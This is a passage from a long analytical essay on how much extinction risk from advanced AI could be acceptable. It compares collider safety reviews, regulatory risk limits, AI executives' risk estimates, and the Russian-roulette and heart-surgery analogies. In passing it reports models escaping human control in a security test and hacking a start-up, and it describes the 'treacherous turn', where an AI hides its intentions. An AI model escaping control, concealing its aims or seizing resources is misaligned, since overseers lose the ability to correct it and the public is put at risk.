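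The reviewers considered black holes, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and strangelets. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract nearby nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. The reviewers gave theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. They also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of being hit by heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, with no atmosphere to shield it.

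The evidence from the Moon has a weakness, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it did any damage, while one made in a collider could be nearly at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists at CERN, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would fall into stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few such explosions for this to be happening often, so the three physicists put the chance of catastrophe at Brookhaven below 2 in 100 million.

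The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that people had called such bounds reassuring without multiplying them by the number of lives at stake. With the six billion people then alive, a bound of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would approve an ordinary physics experiment on the grounds that it would probably kill no more than 120 bystanders. The most cautious bound in the Brookhaven review, about 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

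Kent compared the bounds with official policy on radiation. He concluded that, even with generous assumptions and no value placed on future generations, a consistent policy would allow a risk of catastrophe of no more than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> (a million billion) a year. Counting future people, or giving extra weight to very large losses, could make the limit many orders of magnitude stricter.

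The physicists' best reply is that Kent was criticizing upper bounds, not estimates. The astronomical data could not exclude a probability of 2 in 100 million, but this doesn't mean anyone thought the risk was that high. Kent acknowledged that the Brookhaven reviewers relied mainly on theory, which they thought ruled out a catastrophe altogether. His criticism is stronger against people who said the bounds were enough on their own. A practical problem also remains, because no experiment or observation is likely to establish a probability as low as 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, and a theoretical argument can contain a mistake.

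CERN's 2008 safety review for the Large Hadron Collider did not set an acceptable probability of disaster. The reviewers calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already done the equivalent of about 100,000 complete runs of the collider's experimental programme. The Earth's survival is problematic evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed, so the review also drew on the survival of other bodies. If collisions like the collider's could create dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have created them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the black holes and would have been destroyed by them. Astronomers observe that such stars last for billions of years. The reviewers concluded that there was no danger.

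As in 1945, the collider physicists went ahead because they thought the catastrophe would not happen. They could point to natural particle collisions that had left planets unharmed, whereas AI developers have no comparable record of harmless superintelligent systems.

### A number for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wants regulators to treat advanced AI more like nuclear power. He has suggested limiting extinction risk to around 1 in 100 million a year and requiring developers to show that they meet the limit. In January 2026 he went further and said that the acceptable level was presumably zero. Taken literally, a limit of zero has the same problem as any other zero cutoff, and the limit of 1 in 100 million is more useful. It is close to Hellman's figure for asteroids, so it would roughly mean that AI may not add more extinction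 risk than asteroids already do.

At a constant yearly risk, the various limits would take very different lengths of time to reach a total of 5%:

| Limit, if applied to extinction | Time to reach a 5% total |
|---|---|
| HSE ceiling for workers (1 in 1,000 a year) | 51 years |
| Whole-aircraft allowance, running continuously | 59 years |
| HSE ceiling for the public (1 in 10,000 a year) | 510 years |
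| Russell's suggestion (1 in 100 million a year) | 5 million years |
| HSE's 50-death limit, extrapolated | 43 billion years |
| Kent's comparison with radiation policy | 51 trillion years |

No developer could currently prove that its AI meets Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. Even for reactors, where engineers can test pumps and valves and count how often they fail, the NRC's advisers warned in 1987 that nobody could calculate risk precisely. They wanted regulators to keep wide safety margins and use the numbers mainly to judge whether the rules were adequate. AI has no equivalent list of parts and failure rates. Critics can fairly say that Russell's limit would amount to a ban on superintelligence for now. Russell would probably not see this as a flaw, since he thinks nobody should build AI that surpasses humans until scientists are convinced it is safe and the public broadly accepts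 it.

He also proposes "red lines" for behaviour that regulators could enforce without calculating a probability of extinction. For example, an AI system must not copy itself without permission, pretend to be human or advise terrorists on biological weapons. Testing whether a system obeys these rules is easier than testing whether its probability of causing extinction is tiny, but a system that obeyed them in every test could still be dangerous.

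The best argument against borrowing any of these limits is that they come from technologies with modest benefits. HSE lists jobs, cheaper production, personal convenience and basic services such as electricity and water, whereas transformative AI might cure most diseases. Doctors and patients routinely accept much higher risks when the benefit to the patient is large enough, and some operations kill several percent of patients. The case for a strict ceiling is also weaker when the people in danger stand to gain. A family living beside a chemical works may get little from it, but people exposed to a risk from AI could also live longer and richer lives because of it.

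But patients consent, and they usually have an illness that will harm them if they refuse. Starr's factor of a thousand gives a rough idea of how much consent could matter. By that factor, people who would accept a 5% risk by choice would accept a risk of only about 1 in 20,000 when somebody else imposes it. However, Starr compared risks per hour of exposure and did not study anything that could kill everyone.

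## AI developers who name a chance of catastrophe and keep building

No government has set a numerical limit on the extinction risk from AI, so for now the companies building it decide how much risk to take. Several of their leaders have estimated the chance of catastrophe, but almost none have said how high it would have to be for them to stop. The clearest exception is Scott Aaronson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for two years but never ran an AI company.

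### Aaronson's two figures of 2%

In February 2023, people kept telling Aaronson that OpenAI was endangering humanity by rushing ahead. He replied in *Should GPT exist?* that he wanted the technology to exist, largely out of curiosity. He confessed that his "Faust parameter", the risk he would accept for knowledge alone, "might be as high as 0.02". He wanted to know, among other things, what came before the Big Bang, how consciousness works and whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

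Under the simple decision rule, a cutoff of 2% means the answers are worth about 2% of the value of life as it is. For someone with 40 years left, that is about ten months of life. Many scientists might give up that much of their own lives, but Aaronson's bargain would also put people who don't care about quantum gravity at risk. The bargain leaves out cures and wealth, though, so his cutoff for AI as a whole could be higher.

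One reader, who understood that 0.02 was Aaronson's limit on acceptable risk and not a forecast, commented that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 0.3, so the limit was inconsistent with wanting GPT to exist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was among those who took the limit for a forecast, and he asked why Aaronson thought the probability was "merely" 2%. Aaronson replied in March that his actual forecast was also about 2%.

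Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, later explained where the forecast came from. He took the geometric mean of about 50%, which his friends who fear AI might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends might:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022.

He jokingly called this a rigorous method that would make both camps sneer at him equally. He also said the 2% covered only the classic scenario, in which a superintelligence wipes out humanity while pursuing a goal such as making paperclips. He put a much higher probability on an existential catastrophe in which AI is one of several causes.

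It is therefore unclear whether Aaronson is within his own limit. His cutoff applies to any existential catastrophe, while his estimate covers only one type. The cutoff should be compared with the risk that AI adds to the total, which he didn't estimate. He thought the risk from nuclear war, climate change and other dangers was already far above 2% before AI. If AI's chance of saving humanity is also 2%, as his estimates allow, and "saving" means preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened, the two chances cancel out and AI adds no extinction risk. That would be a good argument for proceeding, since it weighs lives against other lives rather than against wealth or knowledge. But Aaronson admitted that his reasons for such estimates might end in "made-up numbers".

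He also argued that stopping a technology can do great harm. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but in his view they increased fossil fuel use and so contributed to climate change. The example shows that caution has costs, but unlike extinction, a decision not to build reactors can be reversed.

### What the heads of the companies have said

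Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and also develops AI models, has gone further than the other chief executives. In March 2025 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, asked him whether he still believed that, and he stood by the range, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026). A Chinese account, IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险* (2026), reported that Beddoes supplied the numbers and then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of exploding. Musk said he would, and added that if you can't do anything about the danger, all that remains is to make a bad outcome as unlikely as possible.

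In the same interview he said that even if a stop button existed, humanity probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome is unprecedented abundance for everyone. Here he accepts the risk explicitly, and more clearly than in his answer about the rocket, because a button that stopped everyone would remove the excuse that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

His reason is weak because abundance can be the most likely outcome and still not be worth a 20% chance of extinction. Stuart Russell has compared the AI race to Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*), and surviving is also the most likely outcome of that game.

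In an interview, Musk summed up his attitude to AI as "enjoy the ride". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) noted that he recorded it the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked a start-up.

Musk's estimate of catastrophe seems to leave out futures in which humanity loses control but lives comfortably. He told Beddoes that humans were unlikely to be in charge in ten years. In October 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he expected superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, keeping its distance and watching. Someone who thinks permanent loss of control is itself a catastrophe should conclude from Musk's forecasts that catastrophe is more likely than not.

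Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given numbers as high as Musk's for a vaguer event. On a podcast in October 2023, he gave a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. The estimate included people misusing AI and countries fighting over it, as well as AI acting on its own. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither figure is a probability of extinction, and he hasn't said how much of the 25% involves extinction.

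Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", without saying how likely it was. The next month, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that the upside was so great that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. By calling a permanent stop undesirable, he went beyond a claim about the race to build AI and judged that some risk was worth taking, though he didn't say how much.

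Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declined to put a number on the risk on a podcast in July 2025, saying it would imply a precision that doesn't exist. He called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible, and thought cautious optimism was the sensible course given the large potential gains and the uncertainty. He, Altman and Amodei had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

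None of the statements in the table gives a time span except Hubinger's, which covers the next decade.

| Who and when | Probability | Event | Reason for going on | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January and February 2023 | None given | "Lights out for all of us" | Upside too great to stop forever | Stated, but without a number |
| Aaronson, March 2023 | About 2% | AI race plays a central part in human extinction | Similar or higher chance that it saves humanity | Stated |
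| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | Probably goes very well | Implied |
| Hassabis, July 2025 | "Non-zero" | AI catastrophe | Large benefits, great uncertainty | Implied |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Probably goes very well | Implied |
| Musk, July 2026 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | Abundance is likeliest; nobody can stop AI | Stated |
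| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | None given with the estimate | Implied |

The estimates attributed to Musk also vary. In September 2026, he told the Chinese state broadcaster that there was about a 90% chance of a good outcome and a 10% chance of a bad one, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). That month, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had given him the earlier range of 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).

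Developers can argue that continuing to build AI doesn't mean they accept the risk, because a company that stopped would only hand the lead to a rival that might be less careful. Russell, one of their harshest critics, partly agrees. He believes each chief executive wants to stop but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would remove the executive.

This defence gets weaker if joining the race makes everyone go faster. Some of Aaronson's friends accused OpenAI of doing this when it teamed up with Microsoft and provoked Google into competing. Each new company can then point to the others as its reason for continuing. The defence also gives no reason to refuse to press a button that would stop every company at once.

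### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

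He was warning about future systems, which he expected to be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger thought the risk from current systems was low.

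Spread evenly, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year. That is a hundred times the British limit on risk to a member of the public living near a dangerous plant, and Hubinger was describing his own employer's field. Still, his job is to reduce the risk. He can stay at Anthropic because he thinks extinction would be more likely if he left, without thinking that any benefit justifies a 10% risk.

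Other insiders agreed with Coxon. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior people at AI companies tended to be more worried. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

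Some critics questioned the motives behind such warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, pointed out that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called it a story that the AI industry had imposed. The suspicion was reasonable because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, though a warning that helps sales can also be true. The suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

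Others objected to the number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) argued that people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold was building on *The contagion of fear*, a post by another engineer, Bryan Cantrill (2026), who considered it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. Cantrill recalled a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends told a room full of humanities students that a computer virus was spreading through their machines, and the students panicked, yanked out cables and ran.

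Gold is right that Hubinger's 10% is less reliable than an engineer's failure rate, because it has no track record behind it. But that is no evidence that the probability is small. Cantrill knew the warning in his story was false, whereas Hubinger apparently believes his.

The remaining critics thought the danger itself was exaggerated. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worried that believing it would distract people from the economic and social upheaval AI could cause. Franzen argued that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AI systems to fight back with. He was more worried about humans using AI to kill each other.

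Musk and Aaronson give reasons similar to Franzen's first. Musk hopes that an AI built to be curious would find humans too interesting to destroy. Aaronson thinks that knowledge tends to improve people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he doubts that an AI could master human moral philosophy without ever questioning an order to make paperclips. He admits that this could happen, though, and cites Nazis with doctorates. The argument can justify lowering a risk estimate, but not to zero.

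Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objected that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. In the usual stories, an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon kills people. If such a virus is possible, someone may eventually make it without AI, so worried people should be demanding better defences against epidemics. This is a good argument for those defences, but it doesn't cover the possibility that an AI would act for itself and keep looking for weaknesses. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was warning about that possibility the same week when he suggested asking a chicken what it is like not to be the most intelligent species.

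Most of these critics reject the estimate of the risk and don't discuss how much risk would be acceptable. If the risk is negligible, developers don't have to weigh it against the benefits of AI. Their arguments therefore don't help a developer who believes the risk is 10% or 25% and continues anyway.

### Whether anyone prices the benefit

To justify building, a developer who believes in a 25% risk of extinction needs success to be worth at least a third more than the status quo. Checking this would require an estimate of the benefit.

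Amodei came closest to estimating the benefit in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. This progress might prevent or cure nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. His dream scenario for developing countries was 20% annual economic growth, which would multiply their output about sixfold in a decade.

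The essay discusses risk but gives no probability of catastrophe, so Amodei doesn't compare these gains with his own estimate of 10% to 25%. For a rough comparison, suppose a person with 40 years left would gain another 75 from the longer lifespan, and that every catastrophe in Amodei's estimate would kill everyone. Success would then give that person 115 years instead of 40, so building the technology would raise their expected years of life at any risk below 65%, a cutoff far above 25%. If future years count for 3% less each year, the longer life is worth only about 1.4 times the shorter one, and the cutoff drops to about 28%, just above the top of Amodei's range.

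This calculation favors him by assuming 40 years of benefits for a person who may be too old or too poor to get the new treatments, and by ignoring future generations. It also works against him, because some of the outcomes in his 25% would presumably leave people alive, and because it counts extra years of life but not better health or higher income.

Altman's essays contain fewer usable numbers. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he calculated that taxing American companies and land could pay every adult about $13,500 a year after a decade. But he assumed that share and land values would only double in that time, so the figure is a poor measure of what AI would add. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he looked forward to fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a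 year or even a month. None of the three essays gives a figure for lifespan or a probability of catastrophe.

Musk's own estimate of the growth from AI limited to text makes his position harder to defend. In October 2026 he said that such AI could raise world output by only about 20% to 30%, or $30 trillion. On Charles Jones's figures, people would need a permanent rise in consumption of 37% to 46% to make up for a 5% risk of extinction. For a 10% risk, their consumption would have to double or triple. Musk's case therefore depends on the far larger gains he expects from humanoid robots, which he says will bring abundance but doesn't quantify.

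Amodei wrote in his essay that he usually talks about risks instead of benefits because he thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the chance of disaster depends on what people do. Someone who believes this has little reason to work out whether the benefits justify the risk, and more reason to ask how to reduce it. But market forces don't determine exactly when the benefits arrive. If a few years' delay would make catastrophe less likely, it would also mean losing the lives that AI would have saved in those years, and Amodei's predictions about medicine could be used to estimate how many.

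## Is building advanced AI like Russian roulette or like surgery?

Developers rarely work out whether the benefits of AI justify the risk they see, and much of the public argument relies on comparisons instead. Critics accuse the AI companies of playing Russian roulette, in which a player has a one-in-six chance of shooting himself in the head. Nick Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

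### The roulette charge

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can control an AI that keeps improving itself. To control it, people would have to explain its choices, predict them and verify the predictions, which they can't do reliably even with today's systems. Hunt and Yampolskiy thought giving AI benevolent goals would help somewhat, but the result would still be roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They wanted a pause and saw no hurry to develop superintelligence.

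At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell said governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty", according to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026). On the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*, he said that greed was driving the companies, that the odds were "worse than playing Russian roulette" even by the developers' own estimates, and that the companies were putting a gun to children's heads without permission.

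Someone who compares building advanced AI to Russian roulette may be making four separate claims: that the odds of disaster are around one in six, that developers gain nothing to justify those odds, that they impose the risk on other people, and that they take it again with each more powerful system.

Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries a 16.7% risk of death. Russell's comparison fits the developers' estimates only at the top of their range, since Musk's 10% to 20% spans that figure and Amodei's 25% includes disasters short of extinction. A 5% risk is equivalent to one bullet in a revolver with 20 chambers. Hunt and Yampolskiy's version, with five bullets in six chambers, would carry an 83% risk.

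Whether Russian roulette is worth playing depends on the prize as well as the odds. For someone with 40 years left to live, pulling the trigger once with one live round in six chambers reduces life expectancy by nearly seven years, and eight extra years for surviving would make up for it. With Bostrom's prize, a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, even a player facing five live rounds would have an average of 233 years to live, instead of 40. Discounting future years at 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk of death to about 30%, which would allow one live round but not two. Most people would presumably refuse to play on any of these terms, and they may do so because they don't believe in the prize or because they care about something other than their average number of years.

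### Pulling the trigger again

A risk that looks small for one AI system adds up over several, as in Häggström's example of 35 releases. If five generations of AI each carry an independent 3% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all five is 0.97<sup>5</sup>, or about 86%, so the total risk is about 14%. A sixth generation brings it to 16.7%, the same as one pull of the trigger in ordinary Russian roulette.

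The risk probably wouldn't stay at 3%, though. If it starts there and halves with each generation, the total risk never reaches 6%. If it starts at 1% and doubles each time, the total after five generations is 28%. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on whether safety methods improve faster than the systems become dangerous.

The generations may not be independent either. A roulette player who spins the cylinder before every pull learns nothing from having survived the last one. But if the main danger is a shared flaw that would show up in the first generation, five releases are hardly riskier than one, and a harmless first release is evidence that the rest will be safe. Hunt and Yampolskiy, partly crediting Bostrom, argue that such evidence may be misleading because an AI could make a "treacherous turn", hiding its abilities or intentions until it is too late to stop it.

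Yampolskiy has since argued that no finite pause would be enough, and he wants a permanent ban. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, even if hackers get in or AI becomes far more advanced. That standard is less extreme if new systems keep arriving indefinitely, because their risks add up. For a century of yearly releases to carry a total risk of 5%, each one could carry only about 0.05%.

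In Bostrom's comparison, by contrast, the patient has one operation and is cured. He models superintelligence as a single launch, though he acknowledges that in practice it might arrive in steps. He also expects a superintelligence with the right goals to protect humanity from other dangers. If those include dangerous AI built later, the first success ends the series of gambles. Yampolskiy doesn't think any success would end it, so the two could agree on how repeated risks add up and still disagree about how many times humanity has to take them.

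### Bostrom's heart patient

Bostrom describes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who can expect to live for several more months. The daily chance of a fatal heart attack is small, but it accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how much they value later years, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

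Nick Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position because disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day and will eventually kill everyone now alive. He was replying partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-time writers on AI risk who called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, he said such arguments had irked him and that it was even more probable that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

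He uses "everyone dies" differently from Yudkowsky and Soares. Without superintelligence, the people now alive will die at different times, most of them decades from now, and will probably leave descendants. In the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, everyone dies at about the same time and nobody comes after them.

| | Russian roulette | Heart surgery | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
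| Danger of doing nothing | None | Death within months | Everyone now alive dies eventually, but humanity probably continues |
| Gain from success | None | Years of better life | Possibly centuries of healthy life |
| Who bears the risk | The player | The patient | Everyone |
| Who chooses | The player | The patient | Mostly companies and governments |
| Effect of waiting | None | A better surgeon, or death before the operation | Disputed |
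| Evidence of skill | Irrelevant | Results of past operations | No past operations |
| Who is left after a failure | Everyone else | Everyone else | Nobody |

In ordinary Russian roulette the player risks only his own life, so Russell had to change the game to make his point about permission. Surgery matches the first two rows of the table better than roulette does, but it fits the other rows poorly.

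### What happens without the operation

Bostrom is right that the roulette analogy misrepresents the alternative to building superintelligence. A roulette player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas humanity without superintelligence still faces disease, ageing and war. Hunt and Yampolskiy's remark that there is no hurry is hard to defend to someone dying of cancer.

But most people are in far less immediate danger than the heart patient. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left. A closer comparison would be an untested operation to stop ageing in a healthy 30-year-old. That person might still want the operation, but could wait a few years to see whether it became safer.

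The case for haste also varies between patients. An 80-year-old may well die during a ten-year delay, whereas a ten-year-old almost certainly won't. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, so he thinks giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving faster. A hospital can operate on the sick and leave the healthy alone, but superintelligence would expose the ten-year-old to the risk as well.

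Other treatments may also exist. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would like humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after taking the time to do it properly. In the meantime, they recommend gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI that works only on narrow problems. For people who would die before these arrive, they suggest preserving the brain, because they think an AI that could offer immortality could almost surely restore a person from a well-preserved brain.

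Bostrom agrees that better medicine would change the calculation. He estimates that if people could be confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. He is less hopeful that this will happen soon, because progress on ageing has been slow. He thinks current methods of preserving the brain may already work, but hardly anyone uses them.

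Yudkowsky and Soares also say that delay wouldn't cause additional deaths, because superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. This reply works only if disaster is nearly certain. At a 5% risk, a launch would probably save most of the patients who would have died during the delay, if the cures came quickly. Someone who accepts that estimate and still wants to wait needs a different argument, such as evidence that the other treatments will arrive soon or that the risk will fall.

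### Nobody asked the patient

A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient commits a crime, even if the operation is likely to help. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent", and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

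Häggström also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes. He guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender could reply that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström doesn't reject all paternalism, but he won't accept a version that would probably kill everyone it was supposed to help.

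Bostrom answered similar objections from critics online. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision in the surgery example, and that the analysis can inform the decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation but a weaker one of the comparison, because readers naturally assume that a surgery patient has agreed to the operation. Whatever the right standard of consent is, AI companies can't meet it just by showing that the technology would be good for people.

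Another difference from surgery is that the people who bear the risk of advanced AI may not get its benefits. Bostrom assumes in his basic calculation that everyone would live longer, and critics asked why the owners of superintelligence would share its benefits so widely. He acknowledges that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he leaves most questions about how the benefits are distributed to others.

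### Waiting for a better surgeon

When a heart surgeon quotes a 5% risk of death, the number normally comes from the outcomes of earlier patients, but AI developers have no such record. At a festival in 2023, Russell asked his audience whether they would board an untested plane, and said that even sandwiches were much more regulated than AI (Fortune, 2023). Hunt and Yampolskiy put the burden of proof on the companies. If they are right that control is impossible, developers could never learn to perform this surgery safely, and delaying it would help only if the delay were permanent.

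If safety can improve, people can roughly estimate how much improvement would justify waiting. Suppose everyone who lives to see a successful launch gets the same very long life. About 0.75% of the population would die during a year's delay and miss that chance, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. A 20% risk would have to fall to about 19.3% over the year, and a 5% risk to about 4.3%. This estimate leaves out future generations, which would favor waiting, and the better quality of life that success might bring, which would favor launching sooner. In Bostrom's fuller model, the best choice is usually to launch at once or within a few years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

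Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system in front of them, so he would move quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before they deploy it widely. One critic compared this to speeding towards a cliff and braking at the last moment. The surgical equivalent is a surgeon who plans to learn most of the procedure with the patient already under anaesthetic. That could work if the surgeon can stop, but Bostrom notes that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Russell's view that no chief executive can stop racing on their own suggests that they might not be.

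Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could make developing advanced AI more dangerous. Work might move to secret projects or less careful countries. Computing power could build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and the benefits of advanced AI would be lost. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that today's developers are skilled enough to proceed safely.

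### When the patient is the whole species

Unlike extinction, a patient's death in surgery leaves the rest of humanity alive. Bostrom's comparison deliberately omits this difference because his paper takes the person-affecting view. He told his online critics that he would not argue that this view is correct, and that it might be one part of a better one. This did not satisfy them, because he writes without qualification that surgery, not roulette, is the appropriate comparison. They have a point, because his claim should be conditional: surgery is the better comparison if the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of the people in it. Many people who find the comparison persuasive would reject that condition.

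Existing people also want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, and a calculation about their interests could include those wishes. Bostrom considers how much people care about each other, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, because old people who care about their grandchildren would rather wait, while young people who care about their grandparents would rather hurry. Häggström objects that this leaves out concern for people who haven't been born.

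Some critics argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom pointed out that voters and governments mostly look after people now alive, and that governments often leave large debts to future generations. His critics replied that governments also plan to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Both observations are true, and both fit the ordinary view that future people matter, but less than present people. Even on that view, extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent future people from existing.

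Another objection applies even if only people alive today count. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that his probability of doom could stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. One reader applied this to a policy that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The policy would pass Bostrom's simplest test because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would compare it to surgery, since it would kill most people to extend the lives of the rest.

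A defender can answer that in the extinction gamble nobody dies for someone else's benefit, since everyone wins or loses together. That is a real moral difference, but only if everyone shares in the benefits. This difference also means the average can't be the whole justification, because the average is the same in both cases.

Neither comparison has an obvious place for two other possibilities. Some critics feared that a nearly successful attempt to control AI could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever owned it, which would make the gamble worse than a simple risk of death. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would make the gamble better.

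### What the comparisons settle

The surgery comparison rebuts the claim that no sane person would accept a few percent chance of death, because patients do so every day. Roulette better illustrates the power that companies have over everyone else, as long as the companies point the gun at other people, as in Russell's version. Under either comparison, repeated risks add up, so anyone who quotes a risk for one model should also say how many more they expect to build.

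On the remaining questions, people choose a comparison to match what they already believe. Whether the patient should have the operation depends on how likely disaster is, whether delay would reduce the risk, and how bad human extinction would be. Hunt and Yampolskiy could accept the surgical comparison without changing their minds, because they would say that the surgeon has never done this operation before and that almost every patient will die.

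## Charles Jones's model: economic growth against extinction

To weigh AI's benefits against the risk of human extinction, Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much better AI could make life, mainly through faster economic growth. He presented an early answer in May 2023 at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, released a working paper that November, and published it in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

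Jones calls the problem the Oppenheimer question. In the film *Oppenheimer*, the physicists report that the chance of igniting the atmosphere is very small. In *Chad Jones* (2025), the San Francisco Fed's transcript of a talk, Jones explains that he wanted to know how small it would have to be to be acceptable. He built one model in which people choose how long to run a dangerous AI, and another in which they decide once and for all whether to use it.

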